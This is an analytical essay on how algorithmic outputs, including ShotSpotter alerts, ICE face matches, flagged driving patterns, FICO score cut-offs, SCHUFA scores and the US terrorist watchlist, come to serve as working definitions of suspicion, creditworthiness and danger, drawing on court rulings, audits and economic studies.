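### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that American police departments use to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out sounds that might be shots and calculates where they came from. A company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. When Chicago used the system, the city sent officers to the location after an alert.

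The alerts can affect a legal standard called reasonable suspicion. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop someone if they can point to specific reasons to suspect criminal activity. This requires more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest. In 2000 the Court held that being in an area of expected crime is not enough by itself to justify a stop, although officers may consider whether they are in a "high-crime area". It did not say how much crime an area needs to qualify.

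In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that the city sent police to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Officers documented at least one stop under the same event number for 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%. They recovered a gun in 152 of those events.

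These figures concern officers who were responding to a particular alert. The Inspector General's staff also searched officers' written accounts of other stops and found 1,366 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share an event number with any alert. They read 72 of these, one per quarter from each of the 12 districts with sensors. Thirteen were responses to a specific alert that officers had filed under another number. In ten of the 72, officers cited the frequency of past alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did during the stop.

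In one of the ten stops, officers patrolling an area they described as known for its high volume of alerts approached a car parked too far from the kerb. A passenger with trembling hands reached towards his waist and leaned forward. An officer patted him down, partly because of the "known violent area", and found no weapon. In another stop, a man crossing the street swore at the officers, who noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket. They wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts and the gang activity nearby, but they found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from the police and threw a gun onto a roof.

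Press coverage overstated this finding. Government Technology reported about 1,300 stops in which officers' general knowledge of alerts had contributed to the reason for the stop. That is roughly the number of reports containing the keyword, most of which the Inspector General's office did not read in detail. If the sample were representative, ten out of 72 would imply about 190 such stops. Even that estimate is rough, because the sample weighted districts equally, regardless of how many reports each had.

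The ten reports are still good evidence of how an output can enter a definition. The officers had formed a belief about a neighbourhood from many past alerts, and they used it to interpret a bulge in a pocket during stops that no alert had prompted. Every alert added equally to an area's reputation for gunfire, whether officers found a wounded person at the scene or nothing at all, and about nine in ten left no record of a gun crime. A district without sensors couldn't build up that reputation, however many shots people fired there.

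The sample shows that officers used ShotSpotter alerts to justify stops. The Inspector General concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceive and treat people in these areas. But the officers also cited gangs, calls about armed people and suspicious movements, and might have made the same stops in 2010, before the sensors arrived, with a different phrase in the report. Without comparable reports from that period, it is unclear whether alerts caused officers to stop people they would otherwise have let pass.

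SoundThinking, which runs the system, disputes critics' interpretation of these figures in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*. It points out that officers may find no evidence of a real shooting because they arrived late, the shooter picked up the casings or witnesses left. This is a fair objection to reading the figures as a 90% error rate. The company puts the rate of false alerts at 0.5% across all its customers over four years, citing an outside analytics firm. It also argues that an alert is "itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred".

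An alert comes with a recording that a defence lawyer or an independent expert can listen to, so it offers more than a score. But if an alert is sufficient evidence of gunfire, it counts as correct even when nothing else supports it, and it is hard to see how anyone would discover a false one. SoundThinking's reply does not explain how the analysts established that there had been no gunfire. It does say that the Chicago police had given no indication of an ongoing problem with false alerts, but officers who find an empty street usually cannot know whether someone fired a gun there ten minutes earlier.

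### Face matches and proof of citizenship

Whether someone is an American citizen is a more definite question than whether a neighbourhood is dangerous, and a birth certificate is usually good evidence of citizenship. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match and returns a name and an immigration status.

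In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that ICE officials had told the committee an apparent match by the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as an alien.

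If this account is accurate, a match has become the working definition of being deportable, at least when an officer decides whether to detain someone, although the statute still makes citizenship depend on facts such as where a person was born. People in the experiments were free to reject the advice and failed to, whereas here an agency would be giving its officers permission to disregard contrary evidence. But the account is second-hand, from a political opponent of the policy, and Thompson did not quote a written rule. The account also does not include how often officers reject a document.

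Other parts of the same government department treat matches differently. According to a letter to the Department of Homeland Security from EPIC, a privacy organisation, and 24 other groups (EPIC, 2025), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, does not treat face recognition as definitive proof of identity. When there is a problem with a match, its officers check documents such as passports. The groups also cited a 2023 departmental directive under which face recognition used for identification may not be the sole basis for law enforcement action, and asked whether it was still in force. The written policy, the practice at CBP and the reported position of ICE therefore differ on what a match proves, although the technology is the same.

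In at least one reported case, during an immigration raid in Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this on testimony from a CBP official. One case doesn't establish the overall error rate, but it casts doubt on the idea of a definitive match, because at most one of two different names can be right. The contradiction appeared only because there were two results. After a single scan, an officer would have had one wrong name and, on Thompson's account, permission to ignore any document that contradicted it.

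The official documents deal mainly with privacy and where officers may use the app. According to the EPIC letter, privacy officers at ICE and CBP accepted in a May 2025 analysis that Mobile Fortify required a privacy assessment but decided that existing paperwork was sufficient. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition* reported that Thompson introduced a bill in January 2026 that would confine such apps to ports of entry. According to a summary by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, ICE had deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. The bill would require the department to delete images of citizens within 12 hours, but the summary mentions no rule about which evidence outweighs a match.

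An officer can also rely on an output without knowing what it is based on. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes the court testimony of an ICE officer who used a program called ELITE to choose where to carry out a raid. ELITE shows where potential targets for deportation may live and gives each address a confidence score. The officer compared it to Google Maps and said he did not know what data its recommendations came from. Without knowing that, an officer has little basis for judging when a score is likely to be wrong.

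### Driving patterns flagged as suspicious

The US Border Patrol collects records from automated licence-plate readers, cameras that log passing cars. In 2025 Associated Press reporters Byron Tau and Garance Burke revealed that the agency was using AI to search these records for unusual journeys. According to Laperruque, the system labels vehicles "suspicious" because of their driving patterns and flags them for officers to stop. He also cites a September 2025 stop in which an officer who said he was from the FBI told a woman on a road trip through several states that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

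The agency has applied the same approach to money. Cushing (2026) quotes an investigation by 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. These accounts establish that such stops happen, but they omit the number of flags and how often searches found anything, so no one can calculate the system's precision.

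Even with those numbers, it would be unclear what counted as a mistake. A gunshot alert is false if nobody fired a gun, and a face match is false if it names the wrong person. But "suspicious" describes how a journey looks to someone who doesn't yet know its purpose, so a search that finds only luggage doesn't show that the flag was wrong. Officers can still say that the route was suspicious and that the driver turned out to have an innocent reason for it.

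Courts can normally check these stops, because an officer has to explain the grounds and a judge can decide that a long detour is not enough. According to Laperruque, however, the true reason for the stops emerged only through drivers' questions and court proceedings. If an officer records a minor traffic offence as the reason, the judge assesses that offence. Nobody outside the agency then considers whether the driving pattern amounted to reasonable suspicion, so the system's threshold determines which journeys count as suspicious.

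## Score cut-offs in lending rules and contracts

Staff can ignore a score, as the Kentucky judges often did, but a threshold is harder to ignore once it is part of a rule or a contract. In American mortgage lending, for example, the companies that chose the thresholds announced them in letters to lenders, and economists have since studied what happened to loans above and below them.

### What a credit score predicts

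The most widely used American credit score is FICO, named after Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm that designed it. It ranks people by the probability that they will have some "negative credit event" in the next two years, with higher scores meaning lower risk. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) says the event can be as small as one missed payment or as large as bankruptcy. Three credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from lenders, calculate the score with Fair Isaac's software. The calculation covers a person's debts and repayment history but leaves out income. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) explains that this is because the bureaus would find income data too costly to collect and keep up to date.

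Many mortgages last 30 years, so a two-year forecast covers only the beginning. Keys and colleagues cite research at Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, that found the score's predictive power dropped by about 25% over three to five years.

A given score doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of repayment. In a Fair Isaac chart that Poon reprinted, borrowers with the same score failed to repay as agreed more often in 2007 than in 2005, which the company attributed to economic conditions. A borrower could stay on the same side of a cut-off for those two years while the risk associated with her score rose.

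### How "subprime" became a number

Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies, often called the agencies. They buy mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders' money for new loans, and bundle many of the mortgages into securities for investors, a process called securitisation. Investors never meet the borrowers, so they need a standard description of the loans.

Until the mid-1990s that description was a letter grade, from A for prime loans down to D. Lenders assigned it using thick books of guidelines, which they interpreted differently, so one lender's A- could look much like another's B. Brokers, who earned commission on each loan, could also "cleanse" the credit reports that lenders relied on.

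In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders recommending credit scores. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, quote the letter's three tiers.

| FICO score | What Freddie Mac told lenders to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A "basic" review of the borrower's willingness to repay |
| 620 to 660 | A "comprehensive" review of the whole credit history |
| Below 620 | A "particularly detailed" review, treating the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances |

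Fannie Mae adopted the same convention within months. Industry insiders told Poon that the company had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans Freddie Mac's new system had rejected. Both agencies built the scores into the software lenders used to assess applications.

Freddie Mac meant 660 as a soft minimum, and a large deposit or a good income could make up for a lower score. But underwriters, investors and regulators soon treated it as the boundary of "prime" lending, and companies that served people with lower scores became known as "subprime" lenders. Freddie Mac defended its tiers with the finding that borrowers below 620 were 18 times more likely to face foreclosure than borrowers above 660. This comparison leaves out borrowers between the two scores, and a smooth decline in risk along the whole scale, with no jump at either score, could produce the same difference.

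The rating agency Standard & Poor's extended the use of credit scores beyond the loans that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae bought. It tested other companies' underwriting software, with FICO as one criterion, and could more easily rate loans from systems that passed. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in the data file, and by 2003 virtually all of them did. Mortgage insurers also built scoring systems. Bhide (2017) argues that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores.

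Poon describes how lenders also changed the way they treated people below the cut-off. Under the old guidelines, a lender mostly tried to separate acceptable borrowers from unacceptable ones. With a numerical scale, it could offer nearly anyone a loan at a price that matched the risk. "Subprime", which had described a loan that failed the test, became the name of a product.

Around 2000, after political complaints that FICO scores were opaque, Fannie Mae removed them from its software's risk calculation and used the underlying credit records instead. Lenders still had to submit a FICO score with every application. Poon infers that investors needed the score to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others. This is the best evidence that the score had become a status, because the market still used it to classify loans after Fannie Mae had stopped using it to judge whether borrowers would repay.

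### Loans just above and just below 620

If a loan's buyer asks only for a good enough credit score, the lender has less reason to find out anything else about the borrower. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested this by comparing borrowers on either side of a score of 620. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost the same risk, but investors in subprime securities followed a rule of thumb that favoured loans at 620 and above. A lender could therefore sell a loan at 621 more easily and was more likely to have to keep one at 619. Keys and colleagues reasoned that lenders would check the borrower at 619 more carefully.

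They used more than a million securitised home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Their main results concern low-documentation loans, where borrowers supplied no proof of income and a lender's own enquiries could make the most difference.

Lenders made about twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it. Interest rates, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and average incomes in the borrowers' neighbourhoods were similar on both sides. Yet the loans just above the cut-off did worse than those just below it. Keys and colleagues' summary (2009) puts their two-year default rate 10–25% above the mean of 5%, or about 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points higher.

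For loans with full documentation the cut-off was 600, and again there were twice as many loans above it as below, but default rates did not differ significantly. That fits the explanation, since a lender who has pay slips and bank statements has less left to find out about the borrower.

Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more than those just below it, even though their FICO scores ranked them as slightly safer. Keys and colleagues point out that a default model depends on how lenders behave, and that lenders may behave differently once everyone relies on the model.

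### Bubb and Kaufman's rival explanation

Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jump at 620 but disagree with Keys and colleagues about the cause. In their view, lenders checked applicants below 620 more carefully because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told them to, and because the agencies' software referred those applications for manual review. This explanation doesn't depend on how easily a lender could sell the loan.

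They support this with a small model. Suppose a share *x* of borrowers with a certain score will repay, and a check costs a fraction *c* of the loan and exposes a would-be defaulter with probability *s*. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *x*)*s* > *c*, or *x* < 1 − *c*/*s*.

Suppose a lender makes $100,000 loans, and a $1,000 check exposes one in five of the applicants who would repay nothing. If five of 100 applicants would default, checking all 100 exposes one and saves $100,000, which is exactly what the checks cost. The lender should therefore check only groups with more than 5% defaulters. Just above the cut-off score, where applicants go unchecked, 5% of loans go bad. Checks just below it remove one of the five defaulters, so four of the remaining 99 loans go bad, or about 4%. The better-scored group defaults more, even if the lender keeps every loan it makes. The number of loans barely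 changes in this example, though, so to explain the doubling that Keys and colleagues found, real lenders must have refused or diverted many more people below the cut-off.

The two explanations make different predictions about loans that banks kept. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitised loans, so they could not measure the share of all loans that lenders sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included the loans banks kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold. The cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

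Keys and colleagues replied that the agencies and private investors bought in separate markets, and that mixing them hid a real jump in the private one. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both an agency and a private securitiser at different times. They found the same pattern among "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the agencies to buy. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then included bank-held loans and still found that securitisation affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out those loans, because asking for documents is itself a form of screening.

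Bubb and Kaufman have the better case on the general market. Defaults jump even where loans are no easier to sell, so that jump can't measure the effect of easier selling. Their results don't rule out an additional effect among low-documentation subprime loans, which are the source of the 2012 evidence.

On either account, lenders looked less closely at people who scored above 620. The accounts differ on whether lenders relied on that number because of investors or because of the agencies. Under the agencies' instructions, someone with a score of 600 could still get a loan by explaining a past illness or showing savings, and Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it set no minimum score. For someone above 660, Fannie Mae required lenders only to verify that the credit history was complete, and hardly anyone looked for evidence against a good score.

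### The SCHUFA judgment

When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks and other businesses scores that estimate whether people will pay. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked to see her data and to have some entries that she said were incorrect erased.

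SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

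Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, but a bank employee had made the final decision. Noguera (2024) notes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had generally understood that a human step of this kind meant the rule did not apply to them.

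The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank had decided, it would have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because SCHUFA has the information and would have no duty to provide it. Treating the score as the decision puts that duty on SCHUFA. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

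The test depends on how lenders use a score, regardless of what the agency says it is for, so it is a legal counterpart of asking whether a score has become the working definition of creditworthiness. Verfassungsblog describes a practical difficulty with this test. The same score could be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does, but the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how the buyer will use the score. One solution would be to count every credit score as a decision.

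A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that a bank relies on the score. If the score is accurate, a bank that investigated every applicant itself could still refuse most of those with low scores. As with fraud flags, the informative cases are those in which an applicant with a low score gave good evidence that she could pay.

In a later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in October 2023 and due to apply from November 2026, adds a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing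 to assess creditworthiness. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

### When the approved score changes

A borrower's eligibility can change when a score cut-off changes, even if her finances stay the same. Fannie Mae had no minimum FICO score until 2008, but it later required at least 620 for loans that went through Desktop Underwriter, its assessment software. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that this requirement would end for new files from 16 November 2025. A borrower with a score of 610 was therefore ineligible if the lender opened her file on 15 November, but might qualify if it opened the file a day later.

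Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator's director, called Fannie Mae's move a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as quoted in Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. These could both be true if the software was already weighing the relevant risks, since the minimum would then have been an additional requirement that excluded some people the software would have accepted.

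Fannie Mae replaced the 620 cut-off with a "minimum credit risk standard" inside the software. This should be a better test, because it considers more of the credit record than a single score cut-off does. But under the old rule, applicants could look up their score and see how far they were from 620. Fannie Mae publishes the factors that the new standard considers, but these are less useful to an applicant who wants to know how close she came to qualifying.

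In September 2026 the regulator opened a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, to all lenders that sell to the agencies, according to Liezel Once (2026) in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. The agencies also unified their pricing for VantageScore 4.0 and the older FICO score, Sinnock (2026) reported in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*. That month 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's software included a VantageScore, and lenders could price a loan on either score, according to Bolivar (2026) in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*. By late November VantageScore had over 20% of the mortgage securitisation market, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

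Suppose a borrower scores 655 on one model and 665 on the other. A lender that still uses a cut-off of 660 would call her subprime or prime depending on which score it bought. Neither model need be faulty, as with the claims office's two fraud models. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reported that the agencies have released scores from VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model for loans from about 2013 to 2025. Lenders can use these scores to test which model predicts default better on average, but the result won't settle whether this borrower should count as subprime or prime.

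### Consistency, repayment and rejected applicants

Scores look better when compared with earlier practice, in which lenders applied the same guidelines differently and brokers altered the reports. A scoring formula gives identical credit records the same score regardless of the loan officer, and a broker can't easily change it. Keys and colleagues also report that FICO scores have proved accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, although one of their two sources for this is Fair Isaac's consumer website.

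Lenders also have a check that the Border Patrol lacks when it flags a journey as suspicious. The bank records whether a borrower makes her payments, regardless of her score, so it can find out if people with scores of 640 start defaulting more often than people with scores of 600. The odd reversal at 620 was discovered only because such records existed.

The check works only for people who received loans. Suppose 1,000 people with scores just below a cut-off apply to a lender, which reviews them carefully and approves 300, of whom 12 (4%) default. The lender doesn't find out how many of the other 700 would have defaulted. If 5% would have, it turned away 665 people who would have repaid, and if 30% would have, it turned away 490. Its repayment records are identical in both cases. This is an example of selective labels, which are outcomes known only for the cases somebody chose. The 4% is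 also a poor guide to the rejected group, because the lender approved the applicants who had something in their favour.

Credit bureaus can fill part of the gap. Someone who can't get a mortgage may still have a credit card or a car loan, and her payments on those will affect her score. But paying off a card is not the same as paying a mortgage for 30 years, and a person whom every lender refuses leaves hardly any record. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and waiting to see who pays, though it would lose money on some of them. Without that sample, a rejected applicant who would have repaid never shows up in the lender's data as a mistake.

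## Watchlists and the passing of labels between agencies

Officials who rely on a terrorist watchlist seldom get clear evidence of whether a name belongs on it, unlike banks that use credit scores, which eventually learn which of their borrowers pay. Most of these officials also can't see why a name is on the list.

The US terrorist watchlist is the federal government's central record of people it knows or reasonably suspects to be involved in terrorism. The Terrorist Screening Center (TSC), a multi-agency body run by the FBI, has maintained it since a presidential directive ordered a single list in 2003. By 2024 its official name had changed from Terrorist Screening Database to Terrorist Screening Dataset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024). The TSC doesn't publish how many people are on the list. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties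 Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism, put the number at more than a million, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Media reports had suggested about two million at the end of 2023.

### From a tip to an airport search

The ACLU's *U.S. Government Watchlisting* (2014), a critical report by a civil liberties organisation, describes the case of Erich Scherfen, a commercial pilot and Gulf War veteran. A co-worker told state police that Scherfen had altered the family car to carry bombs, when in fact he had removed a broken back seat. He ended up on the Selectee List, the part of the watchlist for people who must go through extra checks before flying. His employer suspended him, and officers repeatedly searched and questioned him and his wife when they travelled, sometimes for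 hours.

Anyone who knew about the tip could have settled the matter by looking at the car, but the people who searched Scherfen at airports were several steps removed from the tip.

A record begins when staff at a federal agency come across a name in their case files or in raw intelligence and nominate the person for the list. Foreign governments can nominate people too. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI vet the nomination, and the TSC then decides whether it meets the minimum criteria. The government's internal rules, which The Intercept published as *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2014), state that watchlisting "is not an exact science". Under them, officials should send a nomination forward for further review if reasonable people could disagree about it.

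The Terrorist Screening Center receives about 113,000 nominations a year and accepts around 99% of them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021). The high acceptance rate could mean that the earlier vetting is good or that the final review is light. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials use "nomination" for any proposed change to a record, including a deletion, so the nominations may also include routine paperwork.

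The TSC then sends the record out. Airport screeners, border officers, visa officials and military bases use the list. An FBI system also passes it to more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies and about 533 private organisations, including university police forces and animal welfare groups. More than sixty foreign governments receive data from the list.

The consequences of being on a watchlist depend on who is using it. At an airport, a listing typically means ten to fifteen minutes of extra screening. An FBI background check for a gun purchase takes at least three days longer, and New Jersey doesn't let people on the list buy guns at all. According to the ACLU, immigration officials delay or deny citizenship applications from people on the list. The level of suspicion that officials chose for deciding whom to watch therefore also affects who can buy a gun or become a citizen.

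### Is the definition circular?

The list covers both "known" and "suspected" terrorists. According to the definitions quoted by a federal judge in Virginia in *Elhady v. Kable* (Trenga, 2019), a suspected terrorist is someone "reasonably suspected" of past, present or intended conduct "constituting, in preparation for, in aid of, or related to" terrorism. The suspicion must rest on "articulable intelligence or information", so officials must be able to state their grounds.

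The ACLU objected that the watchlist's definition "essentially defines a suspected terrorist as a suspected terrorist". The wording is less circular than that, because it relies on a separate definition of terrorism. Police can likewise use "a suspected burglar is someone reasonably suspected of burglary" because the law defines burglary separately. But agencies using the list recognised several definitions of terrorism, according to congressional auditors whom the ACLU cites. The phrase "related to" is also broad, and the definition doesn't require a person to have known that they were helping anyone.

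The test that the TSC's reviewers apply is closer to being truly circular. They must find a reasonable suspicion that someone is a "known or suspected terrorist". A suspected terrorist is defined as someone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, so the reviewers are asking whether it is reasonable to suspect that it is reasonable to suspect the person. The law sets no figure for "reasonable", but suppose it meant a 20% chance. A reviewer who read the test literally could then accept a 20% chance that the evidence reached that level, which might mean as little as a 4% chance that the person was involved. Reviewers probably don't read the test this way, because the rule for nominations contains only one layer of suspicion.

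The evidence can also be circular. Reviewers may consider a person's associates, so two men could each look suspicious for knowing the other. Under the 2013 guidance, officials could also list some foreign relatives and associates of suspects without enough evidence to list them independently. These records were labeled exceptions and intended mainly for immigration screening.

In court, the government answered that two agencies review every nomination, that the supporting information must meet concrete criteria, and that people can ask for a review afterwards. This is a good reply to the charge that the definition is empty, since having to state grounds constrains the agencies, but it is weaker against the charge of vagueness because both agencies apply the same loose words. Trenga thought it easy to imagine innocent conduct setting off "a string of subjective, speculative inferences" that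 ended in a listing.

Reasonable suspicion is also the standard for a brief police stop, as in the ShotSpotter cases. A stop ends within minutes or leads to something a judge can examine, but a watchlist record based on the same level of suspicion can last for years. Even an acquittal on terrorism charges doesn't necessarily remove it.

### What the receiving agency can't see

When an outside agency looks someone up, it gets the details needed to identify them but not the reasons for the listing. The TSC has good reason to leave out classified material, because doing so lets a traffic officer use the list and protects informants. But a weak case and a strong one can then look the same. The government does pass on some gradation for air travel, since the No Fly and Selectee lists have stricter criteria than the main list. It could in principle attach a rough confidence grade to every record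 without revealing the evidence.

Copies of a label can also look like independent evidence. Suppose that 5% of the people in some group are involved in terrorism, and that someone involved is four times as likely to be the subject of a certain kind of tip as someone who isn't. One tip raises the odds that a person is involved from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 17%. If an officer found copies of the resulting flag in three databases and mistook them for three separate tips, the officer would multiply the odds by four three times and get 64:19, or 77%.

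Officers then act on the label, which creates new records. Under the 2013 guidance, information collected during encounters may go into the person's file and be shared again. The TSC has described itself, in a statement quoted by the ACLU, as the "originator or impetus" for many new FBI counterterrorism investigations. Someone reading the file later might see that border officers had questioned the person four times and that the FBI had investigated them, without realising that all of this followed from the original listing.

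| Stage | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination and review | Officials must state grounds for suspicion, and the TSC accepts about 99% of nominations | Some accepted nominations rest on very little |
| Export | Recipients don't see the reasons for a listing | Recipients assume a stronger case than the nominator had |
| Encounter | Officers search and question people on the list, and what they learn can go into the file | Later readers take these encounters as separate evidence |
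| Retention | Some mistaken records have lasted for years | Records of encounters helped keep them there |

The written rules also allow circular labeling. A "known terrorist" includes anyone whom a foreign government has arrested for a crime related to terrorism. A foreign government could receive a suspect's name from the United States and arrest him for such a crime partly because of it, and he would then meet the definition without any new evidence. This follows from the rules and isn't a documented case. An encounter can also help someone, if officers discover that they have the wrong person or learn something that explains the original suspicion.

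Mistakes can also persist after they are corrected. In 2005, officials at San Francisco airport stopped Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, from boarding a flight because an FBI error had put her on the No Fly List. They handcuffed Ibrahim, who used a wheelchair, and held her for hours. The government eventually admitted that she should not have been on the list, but in 2014 she still could not return to the United States. The judge in her case, William Alsup, wrote that damaging information could spread from the watchlist through other databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away".

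### Two rulings in *Elhady v. Kable*

Anas Elhady and 22 other US citizens sued because they presumed they were on the watchlist. The government would not confirm that any of them was. When Elhady drove back from a short trip to Canada in 2015, border officers handcuffed him and questioned him for hours about his family and associates. They held him for more than ten hours, during which he needed emergency hospital treatment. He stopped crossing the border afterwards.

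The plaintiffs argued that they had no fair way to challenge a listing. A traveller can file a complaint with the Department of Homeland Security, which receives about 15,000 a year. In 98% of cases, the complainant doesn't match anyone on the watchlist. In the other 300 or so, the TSC reviews the evidence again with the agency that nominated the person. The traveller eventually gets a letter, but it doesn't disclose whether they were on the list. Americans on the No Fly List have a better procedure because of an earlier lawsuit. They can learn their status, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, reply to it and go to court.

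Trenga ruled in 2019 that the ordinary procedure was unconstitutional. He called it a "black box" because people could not rebut evidence they had never seen, and no neutral person reviewed the decision. He also thought that sharing the watchlist with so many organisations damaged the plaintiffs' reputations.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2021. It held that delays at airports and borders, although regrettable, did not deprive the plaintiffs of a liberty that the Constitution protects. It also rejected the claim about reputation, because the government had not made anyone's status public. The judges accepted that telling people their status would help terrorists work out which of their members could travel unnoticed. They did not rule out legal challenges to particular incidents.

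According to SC Lawyers Weekly (2021), the court did not need to decide whether the complaints procedure was adequate, although it doubted that judges could order a better one. The reversal doesn't show that the procedure works or that the list is accurate. *Elhady Reversed*, a law review essay, argues that this kind of deference to national security claims leaves people with little chance of redress. The court also treated the label as undisclosed, although it is shared among thousands of agencies, the same agencies that act on it.

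Little evidence can overrule the label at the airport. According to the ACLU, people on the Selectee List face extra checks every time they fly, however often they have passed them before. In a criminal court, the label would not be enough to convict someone, because prosecutors still have to prove a crime. The watchlist has therefore become the working definition of a dangerous traveller, but not of a terrorist in every setting.

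Most checks on the list's quality come from inside the government. Nominating agencies review their American nominees every year, and the TSC regularly reviews the Americans on the list, but Americans made up only about 0.4% of the names in 2017. The available audits are old. The ACLU cites a 2009 finding by the Justice Department's Inspector General that 35% of nominations were outdated, and a TSC review that found faults in 45% of the records linked to complaints. The 45% figure isn't an error rate for the whole list, since people who run into trouble are more likely to complain.

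Congress's Government Accountability Office reviewed the subject again in March 2025 and made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, according to HSToday's *GAO*, which also warns that people can stay on the list when their inclusion is no longer warranted. The oversight board had also recommended improvements in January 2025. Days later, the White House moved to remove the board's Democratic members, The Record reported. By April 2026 the board had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

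### Drug cartels become terrorist groups

The category can also grow without any change to the watchlist's own definitions. Someone counts as a "known terrorist" if the government has identified them, under a statute or executive order, as a member of a terrorist organisation. Members of a group can therefore become eligible for the watchlist when the government adds that group to its official list of terrorist organisations.

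In February 2025, the Trump administration began designating criminal gangs and drug cartels as foreign terrorist organizations, a label previously used for groups that use violence for political ends. By September 2026 it had designated 21 groups in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (Verza, 2026). In November the government designated three Guatemalan trafficking groups as terrorists, according to *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists* (Nagle, 2026).

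Giaritelli (2026) reported in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, a sixteenfold increase that the article attributes to the cartel designations. A trafficker who crossed the border in 2024 and again in 2026 could have been doing the same thing both times, but only the second crossing would count as an encounter with a terrorist.

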